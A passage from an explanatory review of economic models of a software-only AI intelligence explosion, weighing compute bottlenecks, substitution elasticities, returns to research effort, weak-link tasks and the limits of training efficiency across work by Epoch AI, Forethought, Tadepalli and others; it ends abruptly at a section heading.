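Epoch AI also offered two pieces of indirect evidence. The first is that, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at about 3x to 4x a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but not that researchers need as many as they run. The second is that programmers have automated much of the coding in research over the years without causing an intelligence explosion. This is evidence about how research tasks depend on each other rather than about the relationship between thinking and experiments. Epoch AI acknowledged that the evidence was poor and that AI research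 might be an exception, but thought the default view should be that an explosion of this kind is unlikely.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to this argument. It reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times its current speed. It assumes that speed rises in proportion to effort, which is correct only if λ is one. If λ were 0.5, a sixfold rise in effort would make progress only 2.4 times as fast.

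Forethought's best objection is that these estimates have to be extrapolated far beyond their data. In the data, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Different values of ρ are almost impossible to tell apart over such a small range. With α at 0.5, doubling labour raises output by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4 and by 41 per cent if ρ is zero. Multiplying labour by a thousand raises output 5-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 32-fold if ρ is zero.

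Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of workers and machines. Forethought argues that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run value might apply almost at once. This may be too optimistic if researchers have to run experiments to learn which new ways of working succeed.

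Factory data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making them cleverer or faster at thinking. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that it would be six times as fast. A ρ of −0.4 would allow about the same gain from an unlimited number of researchers. If the guess is right, the manufacturing value cannot describe gains in quality, but the evidence is only eight people's intuition.

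Forethought prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mostly because of its judgement about the ceiling on how much unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress. It finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, because these researchers could come up with better ideas, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A tenfold ceiling corresponds to a ρ of −0.3. Someone who thinks compute is a hard limit will disagree, and Forethought says a sceptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling.

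Its last argument is that the equation describes only one way of doing research, while developers can choose among several. If developers can't run many large experiments, they can work on prompts, on programs built around a model, or on training data that AI systems generate. One method that needs little compute would be enough, as long as its gains don't run out.

Forethought concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This is only roughly true for research effort. With α at 0.5, a 100-fold rise in labour raises effort 6-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 10-fold if ρ is 0. The difference matters sooner for acceleration. If ρ is −0.2, the threshold for *r* rises from 2 to 2.6 when labour has grown 10-fold, and to 5 when it has grown 1,000-fold. Automation could therefore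 make progress much faster for a while without making it accelerate for long.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite limited compute, software alone will raise effective training compute (the physical computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software) at least 100,000-fold within a year. Anson Ho puts the chance of a software improvement of this size at about 15 per cent, although his employer, Epoch AI, had made the case against it.

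### What AI companies chose to buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing estimate with one from AI companies. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise their costs, the way they changed their mix of compute and staff in response reveals σ:

ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models and the price of compute from rental rates for chips. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. The regression gives each company its own permanent level of compute per employee, so it relies on changes within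 companies over time.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, meaning that each one per cent fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu conclude that in this version compute and labour can easily replace each other, in which case the threshold for *r* eventually falls to one.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than a certain amount of compute. As those runs grow, each useful experiment grows too. They therefore replaced *K* with the ratio of research compute to training compute, so the regression has to account for training compute as well as prices. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable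 from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same history produces both answers because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. As compute prices fell, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the largest training runs grew faster than prices fell, which made near-frontier experiments more expensive. Companies kept paying for them, which is how buyers behave when they can't do without something.

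The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. That regression therefore measures only whether staff numbers changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and they barely did.

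Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. This is only weak evidence against the first version, because any error in the figures for training compute appears on both sides of the regression and could shift the estimate by itself. The first version also ignores the possibility that better software makes experiments cheaper. In that case, the price of an experiment fell faster than the price of compute, and the correct σ lies between 2.58 and one.

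### Whether experiments get cheaper as software improves

Both the theory and the data depend on how the compute needed for a useful experiment changes as software improves. Suppose a one per cent improvement in software, *A*, means that researchers need ψ per cent less compute for an experiment that teaches them as much as before. The number of useful experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run then grows as *A*^ψ.

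If ψ is one, doubling the software level doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever ρ is, and the threshold goes back to one. If ψ is smaller, the number of experiments grows more slowly than the workforce. The threshold is then 1/(1 − *p* + *p*ψ) in the Cobb-Douglas case. For any negative ρ, it eventually approaches 1/ψ, because the scarcer input increasingly limits the growth of research effort.

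| Compute needed per useful experiment when software doubles | Threshold, Cobb-Douglas with *p* at two-thirds | Eventual threshold, ρ below zero |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged (ψ = 0) | 3 | no *r* is high enough |
| falls by 29 per cent (ψ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
| halves (ψ = 1) | 1 | 1 |

A ψ close to one is plausible if researchers can learn what they need from models of fixed ability. An algorithm that is twice as efficient can train such a model with half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Forethought argues that this undermines the sceptic's case, which assumed that an essential input stays fixed.

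A sceptic can reply that experiments on older models reveal little about future ones, since some improvements help only at large scale. If a useful experiment has to use, say, one per cent as much compute as the largest training run, better software doesn't let researchers run more of them. As Whitfill and Wu note, it makes the experiments and the largest run more powerful by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. On a fixed stock of chips, ψ is then zero.

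Past spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that raw compute and labour strongly limit each other. If a company once spent equal amounts on the two, and its compute per researcher then grew 10,000-fold as chips got cheaper, a ρ of −0.4 implies that compute should have fallen to about 2.5 per cent of its research spending, because the company would have had far more compute than its researchers could use. But OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries in 2024. ρ could still be strongly negative if the limiting input is something that grew much less than compute, such as near-frontier experiments.

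Forethought thinks history is also evidence that near-frontier experiments aren't the limit. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer experiments of nearly that size than it could ten years ago. If they were essential, Forethought argues, progress should have slowed. But the number available to a leading company may not have fallen. A company that uses as much compute for experiments as for its largest training run can do a hundred experiments at one-hundredth of that size, however large the training run becomes. And if a company's research labour grew tenfold while its number of experiments stayed the same, its research effort would have risen about 2.4-fold even with ρ at −0.4, so past changes may have been too small to reveal the ceiling.

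AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu model this as a multiplier for how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If AI systems could learn as much from runs a tenth of the size, the ceiling on effort would rise tenfold, but the threshold would not change unless the multiplier kept growing along with the software level. Better experimental design and earlier stopping have the same limitation, since at some point researchers will have removed most of the waste.

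Developers could avoid the problem for a time by using all their improvements to reduce the compute needed to train and run systems of the current ability, rather than to build more capable ones. Experiments would then shrink as the software improved. The AI workforce would grow quickly, and developers could then put it to work on more capable systems. How far this could go depends on how much the compute needed for a given level of ability can fall.

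### How much of research effort comes from compute

In the Cobb-Douglas case, where ψ is assumed to be zero, the result depends on *p*, the share of effort that comes from compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated *p* from shares of spending, again assuming that companies spend where it helps most. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute was 59 per cent of the two combined. The figure rises to about 75 per cent if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity and uses a broader definition of research. Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint, about two-thirds.

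For the period after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they put the continuous growth rates at 1.3 a year for OpenAI's compute, 0.85 for its staff and 1.1 for software. The calculation has three steps:

growth of research effort = ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

*r* = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

return to labour alone = ⅓ × 0.96 = 0.32

The last step multiplies *r* by 1 − *p*, so the result can be compared with a threshold of one. This is the same as leaving *r* at 0.96 and raising the threshold to 3. With λ at one, each doubling of software would take about 64 per cent longer than the one before.

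No plausible compute share would reverse this result. The return is 0.40 if compute accounts for 59 per cent of effort, and 0.23 if it accounts for 75 per cent. The share would have to be below about 16 per cent for the return to reach one. Faster software progress raises the return more, but Ho's later best guess of 10x a year still gives only 0.67. With compute at two-thirds of effort, software would have to improve more than 30-fold each year for the return to reach one.

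Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models from counts of published papers, and they divide these estimates by three as well. This lowers every central value from above one to below one. Dividing by three is right if the number of papers tracks research effort as a whole. If it tracks only the number of people, the correction should be larger, because part of the progress credited to people came from growing compute. In the OpenAI figures, dividing software growth by staff growth alone gives 1.29, about four times the final 0.32.

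Forethought reduced its estimate much less, from 4 to 3, to account for the loss of additional experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model, that would roughly correspond to a compute share of a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve by publishing figures. Those figures would not completely settle the question, however, because companies growing this fast may not have found the best mix of inputs.

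Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at roughly 50 per cent. He estimated the shares of compute and labour differently, judging from guesses and poll questions that researchers with a tenth of their compute would make progress about 2.5 times more slowly. The elasticity for compute is then the base-ten logarithm of 2.5, or 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour. He assumed that compute had grown 4x a year and software 3.5x, and he put labour growth at 1.6x after allowing for lower average quality and for people getting in each other's way.

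Greenblatt first calculated that yearly software progress was 1.52 times what the yearly growth in effort would suggest. He applied this factor to a doubling of labour and got 1.52 × 2^0.6, or 2.3. Because this is more than 2, doubling labour seemed to more than double progress, which pointed to an explosion.

A reader noticed that the factor of 1.52 depends on the choice of a year as the unit of time. Over six months the same trends give a factor of 1.23 and a final result of 1.87, which points to a fizzle. Dividing growth rates instead of yearly multiples removes the problem:

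*r* = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.5

return to labour alone = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9

Greenblatt accepted the correction, which moved his central estimate from above the threshold to slightly below it. If software progress were 4x a year instead of 3.5x, however, the return would be 0.99.

He then adopted Forethought's view that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of AI labour, which raised the return to 1.8. The same change would raise Ho and Whitfill's figure from 0.32 to 0.64, still below one.

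Most of the gap between 0.9 and 0.32 comes from the compute share. With Greenblatt's share of 0.4, Ho and Whitfill's other numbers would give 0.64 even without that change. The two shares are hard to reconcile. Under Greenblatt's, a company that minimised costs would spend 60 per cent of its research money on people, but salaries made up 41 per cent of OpenAI's research spending. Either researchers underestimate how much they depend on compute, or OpenAI would have gained by hiring more people and buying fewer chips, or the budget categories don't match the inputs in the model.

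### Experiments that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. Random allocation would avoid a problem in the company data, where the most successful firms can afford both more chips and better people. The elasticity would be 0.4, as Greenblatt guessed, if researchers with a tenth of the compute made 2.5 times less progress, and two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, if they made 4.6 times less.

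A test with only two budgets would show the elasticity but not ρ. Testing several budgets would show whether the elasticity changes as compute gets scarcer. A constant elasticity would support the Cobb-Douglas form, while a rising one would mean that compute and labour limit each other. The trial would also have to last long enough for researchers to adapt, because those who had just lost most of their chips would probably do worse than those who had learned to work without them.

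Another proposal is to take algorithms discovered in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If the best algorithms at small scale were also the best at large scale, researchers could do most of their work with little compute, and the fixed number of near-frontier experiments would matter less. The sceptics' version of the model would be more credible if the ranking changed with scale, because small experiments would then be a poor guide to large ones.

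Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much progress came from data, as Patel and Han have since done with small models. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill might consider an explosion less likely, but they note that AI systems could improve data too. The compute needed to improve data could differ greatly from the compute needed to test architectures.

They don't expect experiments to settle the debate. How human researchers work on small budgets may be a poor guide to how millions of AI systems would work, and testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

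## How better software becomes more research effort

Research effort might not double when software does. One reason is a shortage of experiments, and another is that AI systems may be unable to do some of the work. Better software may also produce cleverer AI researchers rather than more of them, which could add more or less effort than doubling their number would.

### A condition with three factors

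Cunningham and colleagues divide the path from software to effort into two steps. Better software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Let ε_C be the percentage by which capability, *C*, rises when *A* rises by one per cent, with *A* measured as training efficiency. Let ε_R be the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by one per cent. Progress then accelerates if

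*r* · ε_R · ε_C > 1

The derivation is the same as for a fixed stock of experiment compute, where *r* had to exceed one divided by labour's share of research effort. Here the product ε_R · ε_C replaces that share, so *r* must exceed 1/(ε_R · ε_C).

The simple model is the case in which the two elasticities multiply to one, so *r* only has to exceed one.

Capability has no natural scale, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the condition. Replacing *C* with its square doubles ε_C and halves ε_R, so their product stays the same. However, a value for either elasticity is meaningless unless the scale is stated.

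Cunningham and colleagues consider ε_C the easier of the two to measure. If better algorithms help a model in the same way as more training compute, ε_C equals the effect of extra compute on capability, which many studies have measured. This shortcut fails if an algorithm's value depends on the size of the training run, and Gundlach and colleagues found that it does. ε_R is harder to measure because nobody understands well how AI systems' abilities translate into research.

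### Better researchers or more of them

Better algorithms can provide more copies of an AI system, faster copies or cleverer ones, as Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out. To compare cleverer copies with more numerous ones, Cunningham and colleagues write

effective AI labour = *C*^γ · *N*

where *N* is the number of copies. The exponent γ is the exchange rate between quality and quantity, since a one per cent rise in capability is worth γ per cent more copies. If AI labour accounts for a share *S* of research effort, then ε_R is γ · *S*. The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers would indicate *S*, but no company has published it.

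Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. Their measure of capability is the exponential of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. One more point on the index is therefore worth about 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Because ε_C is about 6.5 on the same scale, a one per cent gain in training efficiency is worth between one and two per cent more copies. The product of γ and ε_C does not depend on the index's scale, and it implies a threshold for *r* between 1/(2*S*) and 1/*S*. The threshold is 5 to 10 if AI systems supply a tenth of research effort, 1 to 2 if they supply half, and 0.5 to 1 if they supply all of it. Forethought judges that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, which matches the upper end of the one to two per cent range, though its figure also counts lower running costs.

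The estimate of γ relies on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which examines how a model trained with less compute can reach the same performance by using more compute on each answer. The model can, for example, reason step by step, or produce many answers and keep the best. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that a developer could match performance with a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times the usual compute on each answer.

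A newer comparison, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, fits that range. To score 70 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, one model needed 111,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models write). A model trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The difference in the compute used to run them may be smaller, because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

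These exchange rates hold only over a limited range. When a program can easily check answers, as in coding problems and formal proofs, Villalobos and Atkinson found that using up to a million times as much compute per answer could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. When answers are hard to check, repeated sampling could replace only a tenfold increase, using about 28 times as much compute per answer, and more attempts beyond that point don't help. Most of the evidence also concerns individual answers to test questions, so a γ estimated from it may not apply to researchers who choose problems, run experiments and build on each other's results.

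The quality of AI systems may also matter more in research than on tests. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought better AI systems could get more insight from a fixed amount of compute. Extra copies of a mediocre AI researcher, by contrast, would compete for the same chips.

Software can also increase *N* by reducing the compute needed to run models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop. More capable AI systems improve the methods for running models, so the same chips can support more AI labour, and the extra labour improves training. The strengths of the first and second loops add together, so the two combined can cross the threshold when neither would alone.

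An experiment at METR suggests that the second loop is still weak. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. The agents' result comes from one run on one task, but it is what one would expect if agents quickly run out of improvements they can find and adding more of the same labour helps little.

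### Weak links

Tasks that AI systems cannot do at all limit what extra copies can achieve. Economists call such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the idea to study automation across the US economy. (Jones is the economist who introduced the Jones law.) In its simplest form, their equation for total output *Y* from the amounts *Y*_i of each task is

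*Y* = (Σ *Y*_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it is below one, so no amount of one task can fully replace another. With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the equation becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*_1 + 1/*Y*_2. If *Y*_1 and *Y*_2 are both 2, output is 1. If *Y*_1 then grows without limit, output rises only toward 2, the value of *Y*_2.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, a standard calculation in statistics. Computers do it very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

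The history of automation supports the idea. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks, because when machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit productivity growth.

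Jones and Tonetti also simulate future automation of both ordinary production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. These figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". The slow pace may not apply to AI software research, where people already do most of the work on computers.

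### An explosion that needs two kinds of progress

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, applies the weak-links idea to AI research. He objects to models that measure all research labour on one scale, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In his model, AI progress adds to research effort in two ways. Gains in what he calls capability let AI systems do a larger share of research tasks. Gains in efficiency let each unit of compute do more work on tasks that AI systems can already do. Capability here has a narrower meaning than *C* does in the three-factor condition.

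Let *H* be the number of human researchers, *X* the AI workforce measured in human equivalents, and *u* the share of tasks that only people can do. Research effort then has two ceilings:

*R* ≤ *H* + *X*

*R* ≤ *H* · *u*^(−1/(1−σ))

The first is the total supply of human and AI researchers. The second is what people could achieve if AI labour were unlimited and they concentrated on the tasks only they can do. The table uses Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, and gives research effort as a multiple of what the people could do without AI.

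| Share of tasks only people can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | AI workforce 1,000 times the human one | Unlimited AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 10 per cent | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 1 per cent | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

If people still have to do half the tasks, increasing the AI workforce from 10 times the human workforce to 1,000 times raises research effort by only about a third. If the AI workforce is 10 times the human one, automating tasks beyond the first 90 per cent adds nothing further, because the same compute has to cover more work.

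Tadepalli assumes that the AI workforce grows as *A*^η and that the human share of tasks shrinks as *A*^(−μ). As *A* rises, the first ceiling eventually grows as *A*^η and the second as *A*^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort follows whichever grows more slowly, so in the long run the product ε_R · ε_C is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed one:

efficiency returns = λη/β

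capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

If only the efficiency returns exceed one, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. If only the capability returns exceed one, AI systems can attempt more and more tasks, but the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research.

In this model, an explosion doesn't require full automation. People always keep some of the tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues also conclude from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

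This conclusion holds only if the human share keeps shrinking. If automation stopped with one per cent of tasks left, research effort would have a fixed ceiling and progress would eventually slow. The ceiling would be 134,000 times the human level with σ at 0.61, but only 316 times with σ at 0.2. Either would allow much faster research for a while, so in the first years the value of σ may matter more than whether AI ever automates the last tasks.

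### What Tadepalli's calibration found

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns from a ratio of growth rates, as other researchers did for *r*. He measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies and estimates that it grows at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. He uses a growth rate of 0.92 for efficiency, and dividing this by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of very different numbers. Half the weight goes to the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, which fell about 3.2-fold a year after correcting for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally between three estimates of training efficiency, one of which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale and grows by 9 per cent a year. The price data alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the scale-independent improvements alone would give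 0.1. The average is therefore close to the threshold partly because of how the estimates are weighted.

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the capability returns from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He then uses the time people needed for METR's test tasks to estimate how working hours are divided among tasks of different lengths. The share of hours in tasks longer than *T* falls roughly as *T*^(−1.31), so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.

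The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. The capability returns are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 0.39 is 1 − σ.

This estimate looks comfortably above one, but it rests on limited data. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52 and the estimate of capability returns falls to about 1.4. Test designers also chose the mix of task lengths, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. An AI system that can finish a ten-hour programming task may therefore still be unable to choose a research direction, even if the choice would take a person only an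 hour.

To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges for his six inputs. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns exceeded one and an explosion followed. In 37 per cent, only the capability returns exceeded one; in 7 per cent, only the efficiency returns did; and in the remaining 7 per cent, neither did. He warns that the 49 per cent is not a probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

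Of the six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. The remaining uncertainty depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

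Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck may be partly a result of how he measures it. His model counts doing an automated task better as an efficiency gain, even when an AI system becomes better than any person at choosing research directions. But his data track the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which leaves out gains in quality. If a better model is worth many extra copies on the same task, as the estimates of γ suggest, the efficiency returns could be well above 1.07. However, Tadepalli's model also omits experiment compute, which is a reason to think the returns are lower.

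### Growth spurts

Tadepalli's conditions apply once *A* is very large. Before then, automation can speed up research for a time even if the efficiency returns are below one. With an AI workforce 1,000 times the human one, reducing the human share of tasks from 50 to 10 per cent raises research effort 36-fold. A further reduction to 1 per cent raises it less than fivefold, because the size of the AI workforce has become the tighter limit.

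Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts and describe another cause. Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose compute costs add up, and that AI can improve only the second. If *A*_1 and *A*_2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*_1 + 1/*A*_2

This is the weak-links equation with σ at 0.5. If both efficiencies start at 1, each process uses one unit of compute and *A* is 0.5. When AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, total compute falls from 2 units to 1.1, so *A* rises only to 0.91. *A* cannot exceed 1, however much the second process improves.

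The feedback loop weakens as the second process improves. At the start, a one per cent improvement in that process raises *A* by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold improvement, it raises *A* by only 0.09 per cent, so the same effort adds much less to the ability of the next AI system. Progress can pick up again if AI learns to improve the first process too. If the first process also became ten times as efficient, *A* would rise to 5.

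A spurt can also end because a method approaches its natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, no improvement to the kernel can more than double its speed.

AI is expected to help most where checking a result takes little time and computing power. A program that makes a model run faster can be tested in minutes, but researchers may need a large training run to learn whether a new architecture is better. AI development will therefore probably speed up first in the parts that are easy to test. A few months of accelerating progress would not show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, because a temporary spurt and an intelligence explosion can look the same at first.

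### Acceleration in AI research but not elsewhere

AI systems could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which contributes to algorithmic improvements, from broad capability, which contributes to the wider economy. Only narrow capability enters the feedback loop, so it can meet the three-factor condition while broad capability grows slowly.

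The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of *A* multiplied by the elasticity of broad capability to *A*. Suppose faster algorithmic progress raises the growth rate of *A* from 50 to 100 per cent a year, while the elasticity falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Growth in broad capability then slows from 20 to 10 per cent a year. Broad capability accelerates only if the growth rate of *A* rises proportionally faster than the elasticity falls.

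The elasticity could fall because work outside AI research needs data that better algorithms cannot provide. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but many jobs have no quick test of success. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other tasks with easily checked results, such as mathematics and much of programming, while messier work progresses more slowly.

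This division might not last. A narrow system working to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But a narrow system might lack the judgement to find such breakthroughs, in which case it would keep improving little beyond what benchmarks measure.

Slow growth in the wider economy would therefore be weak evidence against an acceleration in AI research. Even with slow growth, a narrow acceleration could be dangerous. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but can bring forward its dangers, because breaking one link is enough to damage a chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

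## Initial speed-up, training time and the limits of software

If *r* is above one after full automation, progress accelerates, but it could start slowly or stop accelerating within weeks. In its August 2025 paper, Forethought simulated how fast and how far software might improve. The simulation starts when AI systems take over all AI software research, and it holds computing power fixed. The results depend mainly on how much full automation initially speeds up progress, on *r*, and on how far software is from its limits.

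### The speed-up at full automation

Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems of equal ability replace each researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. This is between the extremes of how a company could automate its research, which range from replacing each person with one slightly better AI system to replacing each with a million much better ones.

Progress speeds up far less than 900-fold, because the systems duplicate some of each other's work and share a fixed stock of chips for experiments. In Forethought's simple model, labour accounts for half of research effort and λ is 0.6, though Forethought knows of no good evidence for that value. Having 30 times as many researchers then speeds up progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies this by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't lead researchers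 to duplicate more work. The total speed-up is 15-fold.

Forethought also cites five AI researchers who guessed how much this change would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Software had supplied only about half of recent progress and would now have to supply all of it, so a fivefold speed-up overall means that software improves 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated separate gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the result was a 28-fold speed-up. Other researchers guessed that they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their compute, from which *AI 2027* calculated a speed-up of 21 times. Ryan Greenblatt assumed a much larger slowdown, by a factor of 2.5.

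Forethought uses a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. It chose a median below most of these estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easier discoveries before full automation.

### How far software could improve

The simulation assumes that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, the range Forethought derived from image recognition. It also assumes that better software can still raise training efficiency by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought reached this second range by comparing AI training with human learning and then estimating how far AI training could surpass human learning.

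A human brain may perform the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person would reach working adulthood after about 10^24 operations. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10^28 operations, or 10,000 times as many. It allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction, so AI training could become 100 to 1 million times more efficient before it matched human learning.

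For the gains beyond human learning, Forethought multiplied guesses about separate improvements.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
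| Combining and extending the traits that make some people more able | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together these come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

The largest item rests on an analogy with the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. Under DeepMind's scaling rule for language models, which is about 20 pieces of data for each connection, the brain would be severely undertrained. Forethought acknowledges that a brain might follow a completely different rule.

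Most of the other figures are guesses. Tom Davidson of Forethought said he had interviewed people about the possible gains beyond the brain's efficiency and how large they might be, then had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumes. Past progress does little to narrow it. Even the low end of the range, a millionfold gain, is more than a thousand times the 700-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for GPT-2's level of performance between 2019 and 2026.

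The range describes how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. There could be much less room to reduce compute while keeping ability the same. Forethought points out that no algorithm could train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output. Developers would face this tighter limit if they tried to avoid a shortage of experiments by using less and less compute for models of fixed ability.

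### How the returns fall

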